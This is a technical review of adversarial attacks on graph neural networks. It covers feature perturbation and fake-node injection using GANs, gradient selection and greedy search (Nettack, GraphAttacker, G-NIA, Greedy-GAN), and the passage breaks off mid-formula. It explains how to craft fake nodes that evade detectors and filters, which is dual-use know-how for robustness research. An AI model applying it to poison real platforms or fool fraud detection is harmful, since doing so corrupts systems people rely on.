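# Generative adversarial networks for altering node features and injecting fake nodes in attacks on graph models

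## Graph classifiers, fake nodes and adversarial training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as papers that cite each other, accounts that follow each other or products that the same customers buy. It computes a representation of each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. Using the neighbours' features usually makes the model more accurate, but it also means that an attacker who cannot alter a node directly may still be able to affect its representation by altering what surrounds it. Many such alterations look odd beside the real data, and a simple filter can remove them. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried to make the alterations harder to detect by using generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one model learns to produce artificial data while a second learns to distinguish it from real data.

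### The graph convolutional network

The data form an attributed graph. An $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$ holds a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ holds $d$ features for each of the $n$ nodes. In node classification, some nodes are labeled and the model predicts the labels of the rest. Cora, a standard benchmark, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes and has 1,433 features, mostly zero, that record which words it uses.

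Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most of these attacks target, the graph convolutional network (GCN). Its two-layer form is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

In the innermost step, the learned weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ mixes each node's features into a new set. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The identity matrix $I$ includes the node itself in the sum, and $\tilde{D}$, the diagonal matrix of node degrees, gives neighbours $u$ and $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer does the same with $W^{(1)}$, and softmax turns each row into probabilities over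 the classes. After two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it. Kipf and Welling trained the weights with labels for only 20 papers per class, but used the features of every paper in the graph.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, describe row-wise normalisation, $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1}(A+I)$, as the other common choice. This simpler method takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours.

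Averaging helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label. In *GANI*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) measured homophily on four citation networks and found that, on average, 87% to 91% of a node's neighbours shared its label. A fake neighbour from the wrong class therefore gives the model a kind of misleading evidence that is rare in clean data.

### Threat models

Feature perturbation changes entries of $X$ for nodes that already exist. Node injection leaves the existing nodes and edges alone and adds new ones. If $X_{\text{fake}}$ holds the features of the fake nodes, $B$ their edges to real nodes and $C$ the edges among themselves, the classifier receives

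$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{T} \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Injection is worth studying because it is a practical attack. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *TDGIA* that a paper's citations are hard to change after publication, but anyone can publish a fake paper that cites it. Similarly, an attacker on a social network can open a fake account and send friend requests without breaking into the platform's database.

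Both kinds of attack need a budget, because without one the attacker could swamp the graph. Zou and colleagues cap the number of fake nodes, the number of edges on each and the size of their features. Their setting comes from the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, which allowed at most 500 fake nodes in a citation network of more than 600,000 nodes. For feature perturbation, the cap limits how much of $X$ the attacker changes. These caps are meant to keep an attack imperceptible, but they limit only its size, and a small change can still look strange.

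Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes the data on which the victim will train its model. Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention. Fang and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic and harder, because the model retrains on the altered graph. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, consider evasion more realistic, because poisoning by injection generally assumes that the victim trains on the fake nodes together with their labels, and an outsider may not know how the victim assigns labels. A platform that regularly retrains on its live graph is exposed to both kinds of attack, but only evasion threatens a model frozen at release. A success rate measured against frozen weights is weak evidence of how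 well an attack would work on a model that retrains.

A white-box attacker knows the victim model's parameters and can compute exactly how its output responds to a change in the input. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but definitions vary in what else the attacker can access. For Zou and colleagues, the attacker has the graph and the training labels but knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or defences. Tao and colleagues, in their black-box test of single-node injection, also withhold the model's outputs. In other studies, the attacker can submit inputs and learn from the victim's outputs. Without access to those outputs, an attacker has to train a surrogate model on the available data, attack it, and hope that the same fake nodes also work on the victim.

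### What realism costs

A small example shows why an attacker would want strange-looking nodes. Take a classifier that averages a single feature over a node and its neighbours, by the row-wise rule, and chooses the first class if the average is positive and the second if it is negative. The target and its three neighbours all have the value 1, so the average is 1. Now the attacker links one fake node with the value −20 to the target:

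$$\frac{4-20}{5} = -3.2,$$

and the label flips. Suppose instead that real nodes of the second class have the value −1 and that the attacker may not go below it. One fake node brings the average down only to $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$. Four bring it to exactly zero. The label flips with the fifth,

$$\frac{4-5}{9} \approx -0.11,$$

and by a much smaller margin. In general, $k$ fake nodes with the value $-m$ flip a target with $t$ real neighbours (all of value 1) when $km > t+1$. Realism in the features has to be paid for in numbers. It may also spoil the realism of the structure, because five second-class newcomers around one first-class node with three older neighbours is an odd sight in a graph where nine neighbours in ten share a label.

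*Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) lets the features of fake nodes take any value between −20 and 20 on a network of Amazon products, where the real values run from about −75 to 153. A range check would therefore pass a fake node with all 100 of its features set to −20 or 20.

### NIPA, TDGIA and G-NIA

Three injection attacks recur as starting points or as baselines in the GAN literature, although none of them has a discriminator.

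NIPA, the first of these attacks, appeared in 2020 in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues. It treats poisoning as a sequence of moves and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which moves work. In each move, the program picks a fake node, picks a second node to link it to, and sets the fake node's label. The reward is +1 if the move lowers the accuracy of a classifier that the attacker trains as a surrogate, and −1 otherwise. Adding fake nodes equal to 10% of the real ones lowered accuracy on Citeseer, another citation network, from 77.3% to 62.0%. Placing the edges randomly lowered it only to 71.5%. NIPA gives every fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, rather than optimising the features.

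That shortcut may explain much of the result. When Tao and colleagues reimplemented NIPA for their single-node study, they forced the fake features on Citeseer to be 0 or 1, like the real ones, and the attack did about as well as a random baseline. They had also moved it from poisoning to evasion, which could explain part of the drop. But in the original poisoning setting, their code reproduced the published performance when the features were left continuous. They attribute that performance to the continuous features, which would be the same effect as in the worked example, here on real data.

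TDGIA, the attack of Zou and colleagues, chooses edges first and features second. For the edges it scores each target $v$ by

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)},$$

where $d$ is the maximum number of edges per fake node and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are weights. The two terms correspond to the influence that a fake neighbour has under GCN averaging and under a plain mean, so nodes with few neighbours score highest. (In the example above, a target with one neighbour would need only three fake nodes of value −1.) The attack also takes into account how confident the surrogate is in each target's label. It then adjusts the fake features by gradient descent to lower the surrogate's probability $p_v$ of the right label, using the loss $\max(r + \ln p_v, 0)^2$. This loss drops to zero once $p_v$ is small enough, which stops the optimiser from wasting effort on nodes already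 lost, and a sine function keeps the features within the allowed range. Against the twelve best defences from the competition, 500 fake nodes brought weighted average accuracy from 68.57% to 60.49%. The best competition entry had reached 64.87%.

In their single-node paper, Tao and colleagues first optimised one fake node with one edge from scratch for every target, which succeeded almost every time but was slow. Their attack, G-NIA, replaces this search with a trained model. One small neural network generates the fake node's features from a representation of the target, its true class and the class most easily mistaken for it. A second network uses those features to select the node that the fake node connects to. Once trained, the model runs about 500 times faster than the search. On the Amazon graph, it made a GCN misclassify 98.76% of targets, compared with 21.01% without the attack.

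In GAN terms, G-NIA is a generator without a discriminator. It transferred unevenly to unseen models. With a GCN as surrogate and a graph attention network (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) as victim, the misclassification rate rose from 8.45% to 94.60% on a graph of Reddit posts, but only from 21.09% to 36.49% on Citeseer, which has binary features. The attack was also detectable. In their later paper, Tao and colleagues found that after anomaly detectors had filtered the Amazon graph, the misclassification rate under G-NIA was no higher than on clean data.

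### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a game between two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Write $p$ for the distribution of the real data and $q$ for that of the generator's output. The objective is

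$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by giving real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability, while the generator lowers $V$ by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this version a zero-sum game because the generator's cost is the negative of the discriminator's.

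For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form. At any point $x$ the discriminator's choice contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the total, and an expression $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y = a/(a+b)$. Therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

If a certain node profile is nine times as common among real nodes as among generated ones, the best discriminator gives it 0.9. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) accordingly treats the discriminator as a local measure of density ratio. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives

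$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their mixture $m = (p+q)/2$, so $\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ is the expected value of $\log(p/m)$ under $p$. It is zero only when $p = q$. A generator that does as well as possible against a perfect discriminator therefore reproduces the real distribution, and the discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every input.

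In practice, training only approximates this. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between $k$ updates to $D$ and one to $G$, because training $D$ to its optimum each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. In their experiments they set $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. Two difficulties matter for attacks on graphs. The first is that if the generated nodes lie where no real node does, $D^*$ is 1 on every real node and 0 on every fake one, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient to follow. *Generative Adversarial Nets* recommends maximising $\log D(G(z))$ early in training, which gives stronger gradients. The second is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different noise inputs into nearly the same output, so fake nodes that are plausible individually are implausible as a group.

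### The combined objective

A GAN by itself attacks nothing. The attacks that use one give the generator a second task, and nearly all of them minimise some version of

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{realism}}.$$

Tao and colleagues' *Adversarial Camouflage* paper, which calls its method CANA, defines these losses explicitly. The attack loss is the surrogate's probability for a target's true class minus its highest probability for any other class, averaged over the targets, so a negative value means success. The realism loss is the average of $-\log D$ over the fake nodes. A third term, weighted by $\beta$, rewards differences among the fake nodes to prevent mode collapse. The discriminator minimises its own classification error, and training alternates between it and the generator. Wang and colleagues had already used a similar objective in Greedy-GAN,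 a 2018 attack that searches for fake nodes step by step. They note that a large weight on the realism term gives features very close to real ones but lowers the success rate.

In an ordinary GAN, the generator's optimum is $p = q$, where the generated and real distributions match. Adding the attack loss generally moves the optimum away from this point. If the fake nodes matched the real distribution exactly, a small change could not lower the realism loss, but it could generally lower the attack loss. We should therefore expect a successful attack of this kind to leave a trace, and the size of that trace at a given success rate is worth measuring.

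The realism loss also covers only the discriminator's input. A discriminator that examines one node's features at a time would accept all five fake nodes with the value −1, since that value is ordinary for the second class. CANA's discriminator examines ego networks, each consisting of a node, its neighbours up to two steps away and the edges among them, so it could detect that the fake nodes have unusual neighbours.

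Binary data cause a separate problem. In Cora and Citeseer a word is either present or absent, and in all of these graphs an edge either exists or does not. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but these values can only switch between 0 and 1. If a generator computes a score for each possible edge and rounds it to 0 or 1, the rounding step has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so neither the discriminator nor the surrogate can pass any signal back to the generator's weights. Wang and colleagues observe that standard attacks on image classifiers, which change each pixel slightly along the gradient, fail here for the same reason. This obstacle affects the training procedure, but *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) proves a version of the GAN optimum that requires neither a differentiable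 generator nor continuous data.

Attackers have found several ways round. NIPA avoids gradients with respect to edges by learning from rewards, and TDGIA fixes its edges by formula and optimises only continuous features. G-NIA uses a technique called Gumbel-Top-$k$. It adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score $z_i$ and computes

$$\frac{\exp\left((z_i + \epsilon g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((z_j + \epsilon g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

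At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight goes to a single entry, so the output is almost a discrete choice but still has a usable gradient. The noise, scaled by $\epsilon$, varies which edges the model selects during training. To select $k$ entries, the method repeats the step $k$ times, masking the entries it has already picked. During the actual attack, it converts the result to exact zeros and ones, so the generator trains on a close continuous approximation of what it finally injects.

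Some terms in this field are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, and it can include fake nodes whether or not a GAN produced them. Adversarial training of a generator means training it against a discriminator, as described above, with the victim model as a third party. Security researchers also use "adversarial training" for a defence in which the victim's owner trains the model on attacked data to make it more robust, and CANA's evaluation includes a defence of this type. GANI stands for Global Attack via Node Injection and is not a generative adversarial network. Fang and colleagues build its fake nodes from class statistics and a genetic algorithm, with no discriminator.

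## Generating changes to the features of existing nodes

An altered node can be compared with its original, so most attacks that alter real nodes count as imperceptible if they change few entries of $X$. A defender who kept a clean copy could still find even one changed entry by subtraction. Without a copy, a defender can only judge whether the altered node looks plausible, so staying close to the original helps mainly because a plausible node probably remains plausible after a few changes. Because fake nodes have no original, *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018), which describes Greedy-GAN, instead defines them as imperceptible if they resemble real nodes in general.

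### Nettack's co-occurrence test

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, which flips edges and binary features one at a time up to a fixed budget. Because a difficult target may require a large budget, they also test whether the changes are realistic. Edge changes must keep the distribution of node degrees nearly the same, with a test statistic $\Lambda$ below 0.004. A similar test on how often each word occurs in the graph would work poorly for features, because those counts hardly change when an attack gives one paper two words that have never appeared together. A proper statistical test would need the joint distribution of all the words, which is intractable, so Zügner and colleagues use a fixed rule about which words have appeared together.

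Let $S_u$ be the set of words that node $u$ had originally. Let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if some node in the clean graph has both word $i$ and word $j$, and let $d_j$ be the number of different words that have appeared with $j$. Now pick one of the node's words at random and move from it to a random word that has appeared with it. The probability of arriving at word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

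Nettack may add word $i$ only if this probability exceeds a threshold $\sigma$. Zügner and colleagues set $\sigma$ to half the maximum possible probability, which a word reaches if it has appeared with every word the node has. Nettack may remove any word, because removing one creates no new combination of words.

Suppose a paper has the keywords "bayesian", "sampling" and "approach", which have appeared with 10, 20 and 100 other words. The highest possible value is $\tfrac13(0.1+0.05+0.01) \approx 0.053$, so $\sigma \approx 0.027$.

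| Candidate word | Has appeared with | $p(i \mid S_u)$ | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| posterior | bayesian, sampling | 0.050 | yes |
| genome | bayesian | 0.033 | yes |
| compiler | sampling, approach | 0.020 | no |
| robot | approach | 0.003 | no |

"Genome" passes even though it has appeared with only one of the paper's words and "compiler" has appeared with two. The word linked to "genome" appears with few others, whereas "approach" appears with almost any word, so a link to it is weak evidence that a new word fits the paper. Zügner and colleagues intended this behaviour.

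However, the rule treats two words that have appeared together once the same as two that have appeared together a thousand times. It also checks each new word only against the original words, so Nettack could add both "posterior" and "genome" to this paper even if no paper had contained both.

On Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, the test changes which words the attack alters. In papers on neural networks, the unconstrained attack often altered the word "david", which never occurs in that class. The constrained attack favoured words such as "probability", which occurs there 38 times. In papers on probabilistic models, however, the words the constrained attack altered most included "reported", which occurs once in that class, and "difference", which occurs twice. The test concerns the words of a single paper, so a word can pass even if it is rare in the paper's class.

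### Selecting features by gradient

To decide which features to flip, Nettack trains a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. Apart from a normalising term, its log-probabilities are $\hat{A}^2XW$. For a target $v$ with true class $c_0$ and strongest rival class $c$, the gradient with respect to feature $i$ of node $u$ is

$$\Upsilon_{ui} = \left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{vu}\left(W_{ic} - W_{ic_0}\right).$$

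The first factor measures how strongly node $u$ influences the target, and the second how much word $i$ favours the rival class over the true one. Since the surrogate is linear in $X$, the gradient gives the exact effect of adding a word, and its negative gives the effect of removing one. Binary features therefore don't cause the problems here that they cause in training a GAN. For a given rival class, each entry acts independently of the others, so flipping the highest-scoring allowed entries is the best feature attack on this surrogate. On a GCN with ReLU, this only approximates the best attack.

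Changing edges affected the surrogate model's loss more than changing features did, and combining the two caused a misclassification after only about three changes. Zügner and colleagues then retrained a GCN on graphs altered by the combined attack, with a budget of two changes more than the target's degree. The share of Cora-ML targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. This result doesn't show the effect of feature changes alone, because they tested the feature-only attack on the surrogate's loss but not in the retraining experiments.

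### GraphAttacker's three networks

*GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the one-at-a-time selection with a generator that produces a whole altered subgraph at once. For each target, the attack takes the ego network out to three steps, then adds randomly chosen nodes of other classes, equal in number to 20% of the nodes in that network.

The first network, the multi-strategy attack generator, takes this subgraph as its input in place of random noise. A two-layer GCN turns it into a matrix of node representations $Z$, and the matrices $W_X$ and $W_A$ expand $Z$ into scores for every feature and every edge:

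$$X'_c = \mathrm{sigmoid}(ZW_X), \qquad A'_c = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{ZW_A + (ZW_A)^T}{2}\right).$$

Scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives $X'$ and $A'$. The node attribute strategy changes only features, the graph structure strategy changes only edges, and the hybrid strategy changes edges first and then features. A direct attack may alter only the target's own features or edges, while an indirect attack may alter only those of other nodes.

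The second network, the similarity discriminator, takes the subgraph's features or its adjacency matrix as one vector and outputs the probability that the subgraph is the original. It trains on the usual GAN objective, and the generator minimises $\log(1-SD(G'))$, where $SD(G')$ is that probability for the altered subgraph $G'$.

The third network, the attack discriminator, is really a surrogate model. It takes a subgraph and outputs class probabilities. Writing $AD^{y}$ for the probability of the true class $y$, and $G$ for the original subgraph, it maximises

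$$\log AD^{y}(G) + \log\left(1 - AD^{y}(G')\right).$$

The generator minimises $\log(1 - AD^{t}(G'_c))$, where $t$ is the class the attacker wants and $G'_c$ is the altered subgraph before rounding. If the victim model is already trained, the attacker can use it as the attack discriminator ($AD$) instead of training one.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The similarity discriminator learns to separate the original subgraph from the altered one.
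2. The generator learns to make the altered subgraph pass as the original.
3. The attack discriminator updates, if it is not the victim itself, and the generator learns to raise its probability for class $t$.
4. The generator produces a new subgraph. If the victim misclassifies the target and the changes are within the limits, the attack stops. Otherwise another round begins.

Chen and colleagues apply the limits as a filter after generation because a penalty in the loss can encourage small changes but cannot guarantee them.

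Some of these details weaken the comparison with an ordinary GAN. The procedure runs for one target at a time, so the only "real" sample is that target's original subgraph. The similarity discriminator therefore rewards the generator for changing nothing and learns little about which changes would be plausible. It acts as a crude learned measure of distance from the original. In the printed formula, its two layers have no nonlinear step between them, so it reduces to a weighted sum of the entries. A weighted sum cannot represent the fact that two words never occur together, which is all that Nettack's test checks.

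In the printed losses, the similarity discriminator also receives the rounded subgraph, and rounding blocks the gradient to the generator. However, more updates of this discriminator reduced the number of changed edges in an experiment, so the code presumably uses the unrounded scores or some approximation. The attack discriminator's printed objective trains it not to assign altered subgraphs their true label, which helps the generator. Fooling this surrogate would therefore be weak evidence that the attack works, so the test against the separately trained victim in step 4 matters a great deal.

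### The similarity modification rate

Chen and colleagues add a third limit to the budget and Nettack's degree test. They observed that linked nodes in four datasets nearly always have similar representations, and reasoned that a link between dissimilar nodes would look suspicious. The similarity modification rate (SMR) measures how far an attack reduces the average similarity between a target and its neighbours. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the representations of nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\bar{s}_i$ and $\bar{s}'_i$ are the averages over the target's neighbours before and after the attack, then

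$$\mathrm{SMR}_i = \frac{\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}'_i}{\bar{s}_i}.$$

Suppose a target has three neighbours with similarities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.90. If a feature change lowers each by 0.05, the new average is 0.85 and the SMR is $0.05/0.90 \approx 0.056$, just over the paper's limit of 0.05. If only one similarity changes, falling from 0.85 to 0.72, the SMR is about 0.048 and the attack passes, because averaging can hide one suspicious link among several ordinary ones.

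Chen and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which divides the new total by the old number of neighbours and, in the denominator, the old total by the new number. If the target above, with its average of 0.90, gained a fourth neighbour with similarity 0.90, the average would not change, but the printed formula would give −0.44. This looks like a misprint. It does not affect feature perturbation, where the number of neighbours stays fixed.

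The SMR probably restricts feature perturbation more tightly than edge changes. A feature attack moves the target's representation towards another class, which tends to move it away from its existing neighbours. An attacker who can change edges can look for new neighbours that keep the average similarity high. Chen and colleagues enforce the limit partly by filling the subgraph with extra nodes whose similarity to the target exceeds 0.9, a step designed for adding edges. They report no feature-only results under the SMR limit.

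### Feature-only and edge results

Chen and colleagues report each strategy separately for node classification and graph classification. The table gives the percentage of targets on which GraphAttacker succeeded. The first four rows cover node classification attacks on a GCN, and the rest cover graph classification attacks on Diffpool, a model that assigns one label to a whole graph.

| Dataset | Features only | Edges only | Both |
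|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49.29 | 98.41 | 98.64 |
| Citeseer | 61.67 | 98.53 | 98.58 |
| Pubmed | 63.42 | 98.62 | 98.84 |
| Pol.Blogs | 65.30 | 89.99 | 93.84 |
| PROTEINS-full | 94.88 | 63.42 | 97.62 |
| ENZYMES | 88.62 | 59.26 | 90.37 |
| PROTEINS | 42.49 | 81.17 | 84.32 |
| D&D | 58.42 | 83.92 | 96.14 |
| NCI1 | 18.33 | 78.41 | 87.86 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 36.60 | 82.53 | 87.46 |

In node classification, the feature-only attack is clearly weaker than the edge attack, and combining the two gains almost nothing over the edge attack alone on the citation networks. The paper's text gives feature-only success as below 50%, but in its table this is true only for Cora. Chen and colleagues suggest that sparse features matter less to the victim model than edges do. On average, the direct attack changed about 13 features per target on Cora, 33 on Citeseer and 19 on Pubmed, which may be a substantial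 part of a paper's keyword list in datasets where most features are zero. The budget hardly limited the attack, since it allowed changes equal to 5% of the number of edges, or about 271 on Cora if it counts the whole graph.

These modest rates are hard to interpret. The paper gives no misclassification rate on the clean graph, so some targets may have been misclassified before the attack. The attack also gets up to 20 attempts per target and counts as successful if any of them works. The paper includes no feature-only baseline, so we cannot tell whether Nettack's gradient rule would have done better with the same number of flips. The paper describes Pol.Blogs, a network of political blogs, as having no node features, so it is unclear what the attack altered there.

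In graph classification, changing features works better than changing edges on PROTEINS-full and ENZYMES, which have several continuous features per node, and worse on the datasets where the only feature is the node's category. Chen and colleagues conclude that a victim is most vulnerable where its data are densest. That may be right, but the two kinds of attack had very different budgets. At the 20% limit, an average PROTEINS graph of 39 nodes allows about 305 changes to the adjacency matrix and only about 8 to the features. For continuous features, the attack penalized the size of the change instead of limiting the number of changes. None of these experiments has a baseline.

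Nearly all the comparisons with other attacks concern edge changes. In node classification, GraphAttacker's edge attack had a success rate 7 to 16 percentage points higher than Nettack's. It led IG-JSMA, an attack that selects changes using a refined gradient, by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, which is within the margins of error, and GraphAttacker changed more edges. For link prediction, where the victim model estimates whether two nodes share an edge, Chen and colleagues tested only edge changes because most of the datasets have no features. With a graph auto-encoder as the victim, GraphAttacker reached 64.95% on Cora, compared with 61.42% for the gradient attack IGA. It matched IGA on a scientific collaboration network and was slightly behind on a yeast protein network.

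The last experiments test defences in node classification. To test adversarial training as a defence, Chen and colleagues generated ten altered examples per target, retrained the GCN on them and attacked again. On Cora, GraphAttacker's success fell from 98.41% to 66.43%, Nettack's from 91.04% to 36.51% and IG-JSMA's from 97.64% to 32.67%. They attribute GraphAttacker's smaller drop to the variety of its examples, which mix several strategies, but do not separate the contribution of features.

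The explanation is plausible, but it does not show that a GAN is necessary. DICE, one of the baselines, cuts some of the target's links and connects it at random to nodes of other classes. Before adversarial training, DICE is a much weaker attack than GraphAttacker, with a success rate of 52.36% on Cora. After adversarial training, both attacks kept between 56% and 68% of their original success on each of the four datasets, so random choice seems to withstand retraining about as well, proportionally, as the trained generator.

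The SMR limit helped GraphAttacker against GNNGuard, a defence that prunes links between dissimilar nodes. GraphAttacker succeeded on 68.46% of Cora targets with the limit and 54.07% without it, compared with 29.43% for Nettack. This is evidence about edge attacks, since GNNGuard acts on edges.

### A trained generator or a ranked list

Gradient selection takes much less computation than a GAN for perturbing features. Nettack attacks a Cora paper through its own features by computing 1,433 scores, one per word, and flipping the best-scoring words that pass the co-occurrence test. GraphAttacker has to train a generator and at least one discriminator for the same target. If the subgraph contains 50 papers, its feature vector has 71,650 entries, and the first layer of the similarity discriminator needs about 4.6 million weights with the paper's setting of 64 hidden units. Chen and colleagues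 restrict the attack to subgraphs because training time rises steeply with size.

The case for a generator is stronger on diversity. Nettack returns the same flips whenever it runs on the same surrogate and graph, whereas GraphAttacker produces new examples as its weights change. This might help a defender who wants varied attacks for retraining. But an attacker could also vary Nettack's flips by retraining the surrogate from a different starting point or by sampling from the highest-ranked flips. Chen and colleagues did not compare GraphAttacker with any such variant.

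The usual argument for training a generator is that it can be reused on new graphs, and the injection attack G-NIA shows that this can work. GraphAttacker loses most of this advantage because it starts again with random expansion matrices for each target. Its edge generator and similarity discriminator also have weights sized to the subgraph, so they could not process a larger one unchanged. The feature part is easier to reuse because the size of $W_X$ depends on the number of features, not the number of nodes. In principle, it could run on another citation network with the same vocabulary. Nettack's surrogate weights $W$ have the same property.

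### Other attacks on existing features

A literature search up to October 2026 found only one other attack that uses generative networks to alter existing node features. The search did not cover graph models of traffic or malware, so there may be more. The attack, CIASA, from *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019), targets a graph convolutional network that recognises actions such as walking. The nodes are the joints of a human skeleton, and their features are positions. CIASA moves the joints step by step under physical constraints that keep the skeleton intact and its motion smooth, and uses generative networks to keep the poses human-looking. Because positions are continuous, the attack avoids the rounding problem that arises with binary word features.

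Several recent methods resemble these attacks but differ in their purpose or in what they change. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a generator to find the most harmful feature changes within a size limit, but uses them to train a more robust GNN, which also serves as the discriminator. The generator in *AdvSynGNN* (2026) modifies edges, also as part of a method for building a GNN. *JANUS* (2025) is an attack with a discriminator, but it injects nodes instead of changing the features of existing ones.

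Work on feature attacks without GANs has continued. *GAIM* (2024) criticises earlier methods for treating the choice of nodes and the change to their features separately, and combines them into one problem of maximising influence. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) changes the verdict on one sensor by altering the readings of a limited number of others. Its baselines include a feature-only version of Nettack.

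GANs are rarely used to edit existing nodes, probably because the attacker starts with realistic features and needs to change only a few of them. A gradient can rank the possible changes, and a fixed rule can check them. An attacker who injects a fake node must generate all of its features from scratch, which makes a discriminator much more useful.

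## Choosing fake-node features by greedy search against a discriminator

A fake node starts with no features, so the attacker has to choose every word it contains. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed two white-box attacks on a GCN that make these choices one at a time. Greedy picks whichever word or edge seems to hurt the GCN's predictions most. Greedy-GAN also takes account of a discriminator that learns to detect the fake nodes. Both attacks edit the fake nodes' entries directly instead of using a generator network. They take no noise input, and with no trained generator to reuse, the attacker has to repeat the search for every new graph.

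### The greedy search

The search works on the enlarged matrices $A'$ and $X'$ and fills in the blocks that belong to the fake nodes: $B$ (links to real nodes), $C$ (links among themselves) and $X_{\text{fake}}$ (features). At the start $B$ and $X_{\text{fake}}$ contain only zeros and $C$ is the identity matrix, so the fake nodes are blank and isolated. The budget $T$ caps the total number of nonzero entries in the three blocks. Within it, the attack maximises

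$$J(A',X') = \sum_{i\in S}\left(\max_c f_{ic} - f_{iy_i}\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of targets, $y_i$ is the true class of target $i$, and $f_{ic}$ is the victim's score for class $c$ before the softmax step.

Taken literally, this formula would give the search no gradient from a target until the victim model already misclassified it. Suppose the model scores a target 2.0 for its true class and 1.5 for the highest-scoring other class. The maximum is then also 2.0, so the target contributes 2.0 − 2.0 = 0, and a small change to the graph leaves it at 0. The code presumably leaves the true class out of the maximum, so this target would contribute 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, which the search could try to raise.

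Each step computes the gradient of $J$ for every edge the fake nodes could have and adds the edge with the largest value. It then does the same for the fake nodes' word entries. With 68 fake nodes on Cora, or 2.5% of the number of real nodes, there are about 186,000 possible edges and 97,000 possible word entries. Because the search switches entries directly between 0 and 1, it doesn't need the continuous approximations that a generator network needs for binary data, although the gradient only estimates how much each switch will change $J$.

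The edge has to come first, since an isolated fake node has no influence on any target and none of its words has a gradient. But even a blank fake node can do damage once it has several edges, because it connects real nodes that were far apart. Take a target with three neighbours under row-wise normalisation, and ignore the learned weights and the ReLU step. Seven blank fake nodes bring the target's average to 11 terms, counting the target itself. If each fake node also links to nine other real nodes, its own average has 11 terms too. Provided those 63 real nodes are all different and more than two steps away to begin with, they now supply

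$$\frac{7 \times 9}{11 \times 11} \approx 52\%$$

of what reaches the target after two layers, and the fake nodes have no features at all.

### Adding the discriminator

Greedy-GAN adds a small neural network,

$$D(X') = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(X'W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),$$

which estimates for each node whether it is real or fake. This is the GCN formula with $\hat{A}$ taken out, and the weights are the discriminator's own. Without $\hat{A}$, nothing passes between neighbours, so the discriminator judges each node by its features alone. A fake paper with ordinary words and 25 absurd citations would look fine to it.

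The full problem is

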